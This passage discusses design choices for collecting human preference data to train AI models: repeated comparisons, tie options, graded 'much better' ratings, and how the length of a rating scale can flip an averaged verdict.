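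Each repeated comparison costs as much as a new one but adds no new responses. Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating only a small sample. The repeats should be far enough apart that annotators don't remember their answers, which they are more likely to do with memorable texts than with tables of attributes. Repeats add little risk of identifying anyone, but they show which annotators are inconsistent. If a company used them to dismiss people, annotators would have an incentive to memorise their answers, and the repeats would stop measuring disagreement.

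A "no preference" button is easy to add, and developers can train on the results. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this with the Davidson model, which adds ties to the Bradley–Terry formula. The main drawback is that some annotators will press the button to avoid hard comparisons. Separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't compare" would be better, since a developer should respond differently to each. On sensitive topics, declining to choose may reveal something about a person, so ties need the same protection as other answers.

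Asking annotators whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better" takes them more time, but it provides information about the strength of their preferences that repeated choices can't. Some developers already use these ratings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset that gives strongly preferred answers more weight when training a reward model. Detailed ratings also make a person's record easier to recognise.

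Two problems with rating scales are that people use them differently and that the designer decides where they end. In the 70/30 example, suppose supporters rate their preference 1 and opponents give the highest rating available. If the scale goes up to 3, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the developer rejects the response. If it stops at 2, the average is +0.1, and the developer accepts it. With annotator codes, the developer can check whether someone calls everything "much better", which helps with the first problem, but the codes can't show how long the scale should be. A question about what people would give up to avoid a response would take longer to answer, but its scale would at least have a meaning outside the survey.
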